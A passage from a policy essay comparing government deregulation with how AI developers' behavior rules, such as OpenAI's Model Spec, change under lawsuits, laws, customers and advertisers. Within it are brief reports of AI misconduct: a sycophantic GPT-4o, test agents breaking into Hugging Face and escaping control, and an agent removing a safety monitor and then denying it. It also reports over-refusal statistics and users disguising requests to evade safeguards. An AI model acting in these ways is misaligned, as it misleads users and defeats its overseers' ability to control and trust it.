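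*Regulation and Economic Growth* (Coffey and McLaughlin 2021) estimates that a 36% cut in regulation raised British Columbia's yearly growth by about one percentage point. The government also cut personal income tax by a quarter in 2001, and the effects of two such large changes in one province are hard to separate.

### Freer markets with more rules

Removing one kind of control often leads to new rules of another kind. In *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996), the political scientist Steven Vogel compared reforms in several rich countries, especially Britain and Japan, and found that governments that opened markets to competition usually wrote new rules as they did so.

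When Britain privatized its telephone monopoly, British Telecom, in 1984, rivals could enter the market only if their customers could call British Telecom's. British Telecom had an incentive to refuse, or to charge so much for the connection that nobody would switch. So the government created a regulator, which had to decide who could connect, at what price and how soon.

Airlines needed less of this, because a new airline can fly from Dallas to Houston without using a rival's planes. But it still needs a gate and a landing slot, and access to crowded airports has been disputed ever since. Counting only the abolished fare controls would therefore overstate the cut, though a count of only the total pages of law might miss that airlines could now set their own prices.

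### Reform in bad times

American states often respond to a weak economy with a campaign against regulation. Stuart Shapiro and Deborah Borie-Holtz, writing for the Cato Institute, describe three waves of these campaigns in Pennsylvania and North Carolina, in the early 1980s, the early to mid-1990s and the late 2000s. They place all three in economic downturns, though the second fits only loosely because the national recession ended in 1991. Legislators and officials also told them in interviews that a poor economy had created a "need to do something".

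The states mostly changed procedures rather than repealing rules. They created review commissions and required more impact statements. A politician who repeals a pollution rule will face attacks from environmental groups, and perhaps from firms that the rule protects against competitors. Creating a review commission lets politicians claim to have attacked regulation without annoying either group.

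Legislators could also use the commissions to please constituents. A member of Pennsylvania's commission told Shapiro and Borie-Holtz that he had once assured a legislator he was taking the legislator's letter about a regulation seriously. The legislator was surprised, and said he didn't care what the commission did because he had written the letter to please a constituent.

In an earlier analysis of 28 states, the two researchers found that the best predictor of how much a state regulated was which party controlled its legislature, not whether it had adopted such procedures. Democratic legislatures passed more laws that required agencies to write rules. A downturn can therefore lead to many reforms that hardly affect the stock of rules.

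### The American campaign of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove ten rules for each new one, and the White House later reported a ratio of 129 to 1. It counted 646 deregulatory actions of every size but only the five new rules that were "significant". The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that about two-thirds of the deregulatory actions dealt with guidance, policy letters and internal documents, which every new administration reverses. The Agriculture Department took credit for deleting tobacco rules for programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The Treasury supplied 61% of the claimed savings without any rulemaking, mostly by declaring old tax guidance obsolete.

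The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) reports that, among completed rules with large economic effects, the administration's 2026 agenda shows only about two deregulatory rules for each regulatory one. The institute favors deregulation, so it has no obvious reason to understate the figure.

The evidence that agencies wrote fewer new rules is better. They issued 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, compared with 70 in Biden's first year, 54 in Obama's and 23 in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term. Writing fewer rules slows their growth, but the old rules stay, and a later president can speed up again.

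A few large repeals matter more than hundreds of other actions on the official list. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In September it repealed the standards for power plants too. The EPA claims the February repeal will save Americans over $1.3 trillion, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost benefits of the vehicle and power plant standards are more than five times the savings. States and advocacy groups have asked a federal appeals court to overturn the February repeal.

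The Congressional Review Act of 1996 also lets Congress void a recent rule by a simple majority. Congress used the act against 22 Biden rules, according to Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026). These repeals should last longer than most, because the act bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. But Congress has overturned only 42 of more than 109,000 rules this way in 30 years, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* (2026).

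Several shortcuts failed in court. The EPA asked judges to strike down a 2024 limit on soot, which would have saved it from having to repeal the limit itself. Three appeals judges unanimously refused in June 2026, AP (2026) reported. Another judge ruled against the EPA's attempt to let Congress cancel California's permission to set its own clean-air rules, according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*. Repeals were easier when nobody objected. In April 2025 the Energy Department dropped a limit on water flow in showerheads without asking for comments, and nobody sued, perhaps because almost every showerhead on sale already met the limit.

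Delaying rules has been more reliable than repealing them. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the EPA extended deadlines for oil and gas companies to control methane leaks. The extension took effect in July 2025, before the public could comment. Environmental groups sued, but in December the EPA issued a final version after taking comments. The court then dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the first version was legal. Either way, the companies had about four months of relief. In July 2026 an appeals court dismissed a similar case about steel plants for the same reason.

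An exemption can also come before a repeal. *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Trump exempted nearly a third of the country's coal-fired power plants from a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions, and that the EPA then repealed parts of the rule. The administration also took fewer polluters to court in its first year than earlier administrations did in theirs, according to an environmental watchdog's analysis described in *Federal Enforcement of Polluters Has Dropped Under Trump* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A factory owner who saves money by breaking the rules during these years risks prosecution under a later administration.

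### Europe and Argentina

The European Commission has been bundling changes to several laws into "omnibus" packages. The first, which became law in February 2026, reduced companies' obligations. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover now have to publish sustainability reports, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. A related law that makes large companies check their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses now covers only those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Reed Smith's *EU approves Omnibus I* adds that the package removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and the EU-wide rules on civil liability.

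Much of the rest is delay. The supplier checks will not start until July 2029. Similar checks for battery makers moved from 2025 to 2027, and new labels for chemicals moved to 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for most high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for those built into products to August 2028. Although it was meant to simplify the AI rules, it also added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.

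The EU narrowed its carbon tax on imports and then moved to expand it. In 2025 it exempted anyone importing less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. According to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus Tracker*, this freed 90% of importers while still covering 99% of the emissions. Two months after the exemption took effect, the Commission proposed extending the tax to 180 more kinds of product and adding measures against avoidance. In September 2026 the European Parliament asked for a wider extension.

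The speed of the packages has caused trouble, and Foote (2026) reports in *EU’s Simplification Saga Set to Continue Despite Legal Warnings* that the EU's own watchdog found maladministration in the process. But the main EU cuts, unlike the American ones, went through the legislature, so a new Commission would find them harder to reverse by itself.

Argentina made the fastest start. In December 2023, days after taking office, President Javier Milei issued a decree that repealed or changed some 300 laws and regulations, including the rent law. Many more apartments then came onto the market in Buenos Aires. Such a decree stays in force unless both chambers of Congress reject it. The Senate rejected this one in March 2024, but the lower house did not, so most of it stayed in force, though courts suspended its chapter on labor law.

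The need for both chambers to agree usually protects existing rules from repeal, but here it protected the repeal itself. That protection ended when Milei lost both chambers on an issue. In August 2025 they rejected several later decrees that had closed or reorganized public bodies, including the national highway agency, and those changes lapsed. A future president could also restore by decree the rules that Milei removed by decree.

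### What the lasting cuts had in common

| | Airlines | Taxes | British Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders wanted credit for cutting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One decision covered many rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support from both main parties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broad agreement among experts | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Economic trouble at the time | Inflation | No | Slow growth |
| Somebody had a stake in keeping the cut | New and rebuilt airlines | Hardly anyone | Small businesses |
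| The cut lasted | Yes | Partly | For at least 16 years |

The first two conditions appear in all three cases, and there is good reason to think they matter. A leader who wants credit for cutting rules gains from repeal, while officials normally don't. Deciding on many rules at once makes the total benefit large enough for voters to notice, and it stops each group from defending its own rule while everyone else's stays.

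A leader who wants credit for cutting rules and a target for cutting them are clearly not enough to shrink a rule system. In the American campaign of 2025, Trump wanted the credit and set a target for the whole government, yet most of the rules that agencies removed were minor or already obsolete. A target for the number of repeals rewards officials for finding the easiest ones. In 1978, Congress named the airline controls it wanted to end, so the Civil Aeronautics Board could not meet its obligation by deleting obsolete forms.

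Economic trouble and support from both parties each appear in only two of the three cases, so neither seems necessary. Expert agreement may matter more when the rules have strong defenders. British Columbia's government held 77 of 79 seats, so it did not need economists to persuade anyone.

Whether a cut lasts seems to depend most on whether someone would lose if it were reversed. If carmakers redesign their vehicles around the repeal of greenhouse gas standards, they will have a reason to resist when a later administration tries to restore the standards. A carmaker that has only won a delay still has to plan for the original rule and may keep the cleaner design.

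## Outside pressures on AI developers' behavior rules

An AI company can delete one of its own rules overnight, without the formal procedure that a government agency must follow. Slow repeal should therefore contribute less to the growth of these rules than to the growth of government ones, and these rules should change faster under outside pressure.

A *behavior document* sets out how a developer's models should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024, and Anthropic's is its constitution for Claude. *Usage policies* tell customers what they may do with the models. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and the reviewers include lawyers and communications staff. OpenAI says updates usually come from public feedback, problems found in testing,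 changes in policy, and new products. It doesn't mention lawsuits or legislators, but the Model Spec opens with three goals, one of which is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate".

### When a model breaks a rule it already has

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but the test scores looked good, and OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before launch.

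The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI changed the launch rules its staff follow rather than adding a rule for the model. It added sycophancy tests and promised to hold back a model over problems such as deception, even if users liked the model.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's Model Spec already covered this kind of behavior. In September 2025 the company had added principles telling agents to stay within an agreed scope and to limit and disclose their side effects, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that after the break-in OpenAI isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. OpenAI next updated the Model Spec four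 weeks after disclosing the break-in, and its summary of the changes mentions no new rule for agents. It revised the document again in October.

An AI developer gets less credit than a minister for announcing a new rule, because adding a sentence to a behavior document does nothing until the company trains a model to follow it. Anyone with an account can check whether the chatbot still flatters people. Blame therefore seems to put much more pressure on developers to change their tests and safeguards than to change the text of a behavior document that already covers the problem.

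### Chatbots and teenagers

Blame did lead a developer to change its rules when the scandal was about the written rule itself. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta made its rules stricter here by deleting text, whereas that January it had loosened its rules on insults by adding an exception.

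Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's release notes list four updates to the Model Spec over the following year.

| Update | Main changes | Events around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 12, 2025 | Principles for agents, and a section called "No other objectives" | OpenAI had released an agent in ChatGPT |
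| October 27, 2025 | Self-harm guidance extended to delusions and mania, and a new section on not encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | The Raines had sued two months earlier |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | California's law on companion chatbots was two weeks from taking effect |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer rules on how the model should relate to teenagers, guidance on false premises, a section on the model's capabilities and limits, and removal of guidance for older models | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with a dozen or more lawsuits pending |

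The October changes closely match the Raines' allegations, which include that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. OpenAI didn't mention the case, so the link to the lawsuit is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The original suit in August is a likelier influence than the amended complaint, which the family filed only five days before the update, leaving little time to revise a document with so many reviewers. OpenAI was also hearing about other users in distress, and it had already retrained GPT-5 in early October to respond to them better.

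OpenAI gave other reasons for its rules on teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) attributes the December principles to expert guidance and developmental science. Under these principles, the model should refuse romantic or violent roleplay with teenagers and encourage teenagers who may be in danger to involve a parent or another trusted adult. The August 2026 update goes further. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which doesn't name any lawsuit or law, says the model shouldn't use any romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings.

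Experts and lawsuits could both have influenced the principles. Developmental science can explain the principles' content but not their timing, because it was available well before 2025. At least one official saw a connection between the Raines' suit and OpenAI's conduct. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he was encouraged by what the company had done after the suit.

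Many adults wanted fewer restrictions on ChatGPT. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made it "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI could now relax most of the restrictions and announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults.

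OpenAI separated users by age because a single rule couldn't satisfy both the parents who wanted more protection and the adults who wanted less. In Sam Peltzman's model, politicians similarly give competing groups separate terms, which makes the rules longer. OpenAI's principles for teenagers add to the rules for everyone, so anyone writing a new general rule now has to consider whether teenagers need a different version.

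Concern about teenagers has been a strong pressure on developers, and at OpenAI it has mostly added rules. The only removal OpenAI listed in the four updates was guidance for models that predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. That guidance became outdated because the models improved, and no outside group had asked for its removal.

### Sexualized images

In January 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. X first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. After regulators in several countries opened inquiries, it said it had added technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. X's rules already prohibited sharing intimate images of people without their consent, so the company mainly had to build these measures, as OpenAI had to build better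 tests.

The scandal probably contributed more to public law than to X's written rules. The European Union banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. The timing suggests that the Grok scandal helped the ban pass, but legislators had worried about such apps for years. If a developer's rules already forbid these images, the ban adds a legal reason to enforce those rules but may add very little text to them.

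### How plaintiffs read a rulebook

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC on October 22, 2025, cites three versions of OpenAI's published rules as evidence that the company deliberately weakened its protections. Under guidelines from 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Under the Model Spec of May 2024, it was supposed to let people in distress feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

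The family's lawyers say these changes shift the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages (TIME, 2025). OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*).

The lawyers' comparison overstates the change. They read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal feelings is not necessarily asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The February 2025 version also still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI may have thought an abrupt refusal would leave someone in a crisis with nobody to talk to. But the lawyers reasonably object that "never change or quit the conversation" is a dangerous instruction if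 the conversation is harmful.

The lawyers also compared rules within the Model Spec, and a longer document gives lawyers more rules to compare. The Model Spec told ChatGPT to refuse outright when someone asked for copyrighted material, and the lawyers asked why suicide got only "extra care". By this reasoning, each strict rule makes the softer ones look negligent. They argued that some rules contradicted each other, because the model had to refuse requests for help with suicide but also assume good intentions and not ask what the user meant.

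The Raines' lawyers also used OpenAI's explanations of its failures in the complaint. They quoted *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company admitted, after withdrawing the flattering model, that the model's answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Under this approach, a developer is worse off if it drops a protective rule than if it never had one. Suppose it expects ten lawsuits a year over some kind of harm and would pay $5 million for each one it loses. It would lose 20% of them if it had never written a rule, and 35% if it had written one and later dropped it. Dropping the rule then costs an extra $7.5 million a year, so the developer may keep it even if it no longer does any good.

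Internal policies can also become evidence in court, but plaintiffs usually have to demand them from the company. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and keeps old versions online, so the Raines' lawyers could compare them before the court ordered the company to hand over any documents. A developer that published only its latest version would be harder to build a case against, but it would also be much harder for outsiders to track changes to its rules.

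### Public promises as grounds for a suit

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly accusing it of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' examples include the minimum age OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research.

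California followed on November 16 with a suit over the break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta, who had been encouraged by OpenAI 14 months earlier, alleged that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. According to Xinhua, he says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 of them. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also cited a finding OpenAI had disclosed, that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

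California is seeking court orders to stop the practices, any profits they produced, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The penalty would total $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, but $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users. Under the second method, an error in any safety statement that many customers read would be very expensive.

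OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, which gives it a partial defense against claims that the document is a promise. Employers who feared that their staff handbooks would count as promises added disclaimers. AI developers may do the same, which would make their documents longer without adding any rules.

Lawsuits put strong pressure on OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12 coordinated cases in one California proceeding alone, and more plaintiffs have sued since. The suits give the company reason to add protective rules and keep old ones, but also to avoid precise promises. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, partly because published rules don't show the promises a company decided not to make.

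### Rules from legislatures

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and publish it online. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

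The requirement to publish a procedure adds text directly, whatever the company thinks of it. The reminder needs only a timer in the app, so it might not change the behavior document. ChatGPT for Teens has break reminders and cues that identify it as AI, as the law would require. OpenAI doesn't credit the law for either, and it introduced break reminders in August 2025, two months before the governor signed the bill. OpenAI may have expected the law, or the legislature may have required something that companies were already starting to do.

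Legislatures exert strong pressure because developers must comply with their laws to stay in the market. SB 243 and the EU ban both add obligations and limit how far a developer can later loosen its own rules. If OpenAI dropped its principles for teenagers, for example, SB 243 would still require it to give children in California a reminder every three hours.

### Customers who want exceptions

Business customers could have filled OpenAI's Model Spec with exceptions. A crime writer's app needs more violence than a homework app, and a company that sells debate practice wants a model that argues one side. OpenAI avoids most such requests by making most of its rules defaults, which customers can override with an instruction. A firm that can change the model's tone this way has no reason to lobby for an exception. If 10,000 customers each wanted three changes, a general permission to override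 defaults would save OpenAI from considering 30,000 requests. Customers cannot override a smaller set of hard rules, mostly about serious harm.

Governments have more bargaining power than most firms. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on several other uses, including disinformation campaigns, domestic surveillance and the design of weapons.

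In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for a simpler rule that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

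OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It said the agreement limited surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within days it added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. These limits are in the contract rather than the Model Spec.

A developer that accepts the term "any lawful purpose" can delete its own list of banned military uses. A compromise takes more text, because the parties have to define terms such as "surveillance" and "autonomous". Pressure from this customer is therefore strong and can either add or remove rules. So far it has affected usage policies and contracts more than behavior documents. Anthropic's refusal also shows that a developer can turn down even a very powerful customer, though a smaller company might not survive the consequences.

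### Political neutrality

In February 2025, OpenAI published a Model Spec that told ChatGPT to be less cautious about sensitive topics. At 63 pages, it was much longer than the first version, and it made "intellectual freedom" one of its three main principles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. It came out three weeks after Trump returned to office, when Republicans were accusing technology companies of censorship. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had not made the change to please the new administration and that it had long believed in giving users more control. Both motives would have led to much the same text, so the timing alone can't show which was behind the change.

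A neutral model needs more instructions than one that refuses to discuss politics. A rule-writer who permits only factual questions about a controversial subject has to separate facts from opinions and decide what the model should do when a user asks for a one-sided essay. In an example from OpenAI's rules, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model must write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

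In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, a company can disclose documents such as its model's specifications to show how the model makes ideological judgments. This gives a developer that wants federal contracts a reason to have a behavior document and to put a commitment to neutrality in it. OpenAI's Model Spec contains such a commitment, in which the company promises never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. But OpenAI had been writing rules about objectivity before the order.

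Political pressure over neutrality has coincided with looser restrictions and longer written rules. The evidence that it caused either change is weak, since no developer has said it did and OpenAI has denied it.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said the ads would not influence answers, and that it would not show them to users it believed were under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Like YouTube, OpenAI wrote separate rules for where ads may appear, so advertisers can avoid a subject without OpenAI having to stop the model from discussing it.

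The "No other objectives" section commits OpenAI to designing answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It dates from September 2025, five months before the test, so it can't be a response to problems with the ads. OpenAI may have written it with advertising in mind, because users who suspect a company paid for a recommendation will trust the model less. If so, the prospect of advertising led to a rule that protects users from advertisers' influence. The platform boycotts had a different purpose, which was to protect advertisers from what users posted.

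Advertisers may also have less to fear from a chatbot. An ad on Facebook can appear beside a hateful post that thousands of people see, while an ad in ChatGPT appears in a private conversation that the public sees only if the user shares it. But OpenAI's own model writes the text beside the ad, so the company couldn't blame a stranger for it.

Advertisers have boycotted YouTube and Facebook but have not yet organized a boycott of a chatbot, so their ability to change a model's behavior rules is untested. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, which lets researchers compare its rules with ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT's rules on violence or profanity tighten after advertisers complain and Claude's don't, advertising would be the most likely cause.

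### Misuse and disguised requests

People who want a model to produce forbidden material often disguise the request. If OpenAI wrote a separate rule for each combination, it would need 1,000 rules to cover ten forbidden subjects in 20 languages and five kinds of code. The February 2025 Model Spec instead uses one sentence that tells the model to treat disguised content, such as text written backwards or in another language, as if it were direct. Vagueness causes fewer problems for OpenAI here than for a tax authority, since a user wrongly refused a poem can usually rephrase the request.

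Most efforts to prevent evasion happen outside the Model Spec. OpenAI keeps the number of examples in the document small and uses larger sets of tests for unusual cases. It also monitors use and enforces its usage policies. When someone finds a new way to disguise a request, the company can add it to the tests, adjust a filter to block it or retrain the model, without changing the written rule to name it. British tax officials, by contrast, had to name fine wine in the law.

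Evasion therefore strongly affects filters and training but has little effect on the number of written rules. It could still add rules indirectly if courts hold developers responsible for failing to stop it, because developers will then want documents showing that they tried. The state attorneys general complain that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get around, and the Raines' lawyers cite a Washington Post reporter who bypassed the parental controls within minutes.

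## What an AI developer pays to add, keep or delete a rule

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI retired most of the detailed style rules in its Model Spec. It needed no hearing or vote to do so, and nobody who preferred the old rules had a legal right to keep them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company published the new version before asking the public where they disagreed with it.

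OpenAI has veto points of a kind, because staff from many departments must approve the final text. OpenAI says these staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. They also all work for one company, so its leaders can overrule anyone who holds out for a favorite rule, which Senate leaders couldn't do to Senator Ben Nelson.

### What deletion still costs

Adding or deleting a sentence in a behavior document has no effect until the developer retrains or replaces the model. OpenAI replaces models often (it withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in October), so the cheapest time to drop a rule is probably just before it trains the next one. It still has to test the result, because a change that looks harmless can make a model flatter users, as happened with GPT-4o.

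Some customers build software that depends on a model's habits. The February 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to return only code when a program, not a person, would read the answer. If a later model added a friendly introduction, a program that pasted the answer straight into a file would break. OpenAI limits this problem by letting business customers keep using many older models after it withdraws them from ChatGPT, but it then has to keep running models that follow rules it may have dropped.

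Ordinary users get attached to a model's behavior too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying users within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

A developer may also fear headlines about removing a safeguard. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is a small test of this. The old version had a "root" rule, which users can't override, about controlling side effects, such as files that an agent deletes while doing something else. OpenAI lowered it to a default that users can override with an explicit instruction. The timing was awkward because a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

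The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and regretted the change, although the answer he got from an AI model was that it made no practical difference (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Constantin's news story mentioned the monitor but not the weakened rule. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) correctly described the guidance on side effects as expanded. So the change brought OpenAI little bad publicity, perhaps because it was too technical to make a headline, but a plaintiff's lawyer would read it more closely.

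### What it costs to keep a rule

Keeping a rule takes staff time whenever the developer trains a new model, because someone has to check that the model follows it. A long list of rules can also make a model worse at following each one. Jaroslawicz and colleagues introduced the IFScale test in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). They asked 20 models to write a business report containing specified keywords, and lengthened the list in steps up to 500. With 500 keywords, the best model included only 68% of them. The best reasoning models were nearly perfect up to about 150 keywords and then declined, while weaker models declined much sooner.

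Those models are several generations old, and including a keyword takes no judgment. The experiment also put every instruction in the prompt, whereas developers teach much of a behavior document in training. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the drawbacks of a long *system prompt*, the instructions a company places ahead of a conversation, than to those of a long Model Spec.

Even rare mistakes add up when many rules apply at once. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will follow every rule in about 90% of conversations with ten applicable rules, but in only about 61% of conversations with fifty.

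Newer models follow the Model Spec better. OpenAI tested several models on scenarios that cover as much of the document as possible. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The figures don't include the GPT-6 models. Still, the models of early 2026 could evidently handle a document of this length.

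Rules can also conflict, as honesty and kindness do when someone asks whether a bad poem is good. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the written rules. Requests on which every tested OpenAI model broke OpenAI's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common among those where the 12 models disagreed most.

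Since the researchers designed the requests to cause conflicts, these counts don't measure how often ordinary users run into one. OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec four times since. But OpenAI usually handles a conflict by describing it and explaining what to do, which makes the document longer. For example, the rule against lying includes a note on how to stay polite without telling white lies, because the model is also supposed to be warm under another rule. Anyone who deletes the rule about warmth then has to revise the rule about lying.

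### Needless refusals

A rule that is too broad makes a model refuse harmless requests. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 14% of them outright without its standard system prompt, and 38% with it. The prompt included a few sentences telling the model to be safe.

Developers have since greatly reduced needless refusals. In early 2025 Anthropic tested *classifiers*, separate models that check requests and answers for forbidden content, and found that they raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. It reported in January 2026 that a newer version wrongly refused only about 0.05% of requests. These figures aren't comparable with Llama 2's, because *XSTest* consists entirely of questions chosen to confuse a model. At a rate of 0.05%, a service with 100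 million requests a day would still wrongly refuse 50,000 of them.

OpenAI reduced the drawbacks of broad rules in another way. In September 2025 it replaced its guidance on refusing with "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever part of an answer is safe, so a user who asks something borderline loses only part of the answer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns that a model may also draw the wrong lesson from a narrow rule. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution gives this as a reason for caution but doesn't report how often models learn such lessons. If they do, a bad rule could do harm in conversations it was never meant to cover.

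### Rule or standard

By Kaplow's formula, frequent use favors precise rules. A chatbot is used an enormous number of times, but a precise rule can save very little each time.

Suppose writing a rule, training a model on it and testing the result costs $500,000, and the situation comes up in 10 million conversations a year. Without the rule, the model generates 200 extra reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Terra as $5 per million output tokens, so the extra reasoning costs a tenth of a cent per conversation, or $10,000 a year. On that saving alone, the rule would take 50 years to pay for itself. A rule that spares a dry cleaner from hiring an expert would save far more each time.

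Counting the mistakes a rule prevents changes the result. Suppose the rule prevents one bad answer per 1,000 conversations, and each bad answer does $100 of damage. The rule then prevents $1 million of damage a year and pays for itself in about six months. If a better model needs the rule less, so that it prevents only one bad answer per 100,000 conversations, the rule prevents $10,000 of damage a year and takes 25 years to pay for itself, even counting the saved thinking.

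| | Weaker model | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra bad answers a year without the rule | 10,000 | 100 |
| Damage the rule prevents | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Thinking the rule saves | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Time for the rule to pay for itself | 6 months | 25 years |

A legislature that has already paid to write the solvent rule can leave it in the code almost for free. An AI developer has to test the rule again on each new model, and perhaps train for it again. If that costs $50,000 a year and the rule saves only $20,000 a year, the developer saves money by deleting it. AI developers therefore have a financial incentive to delete old rules, one that legislatures mostly lack and that gets stronger as models improve.

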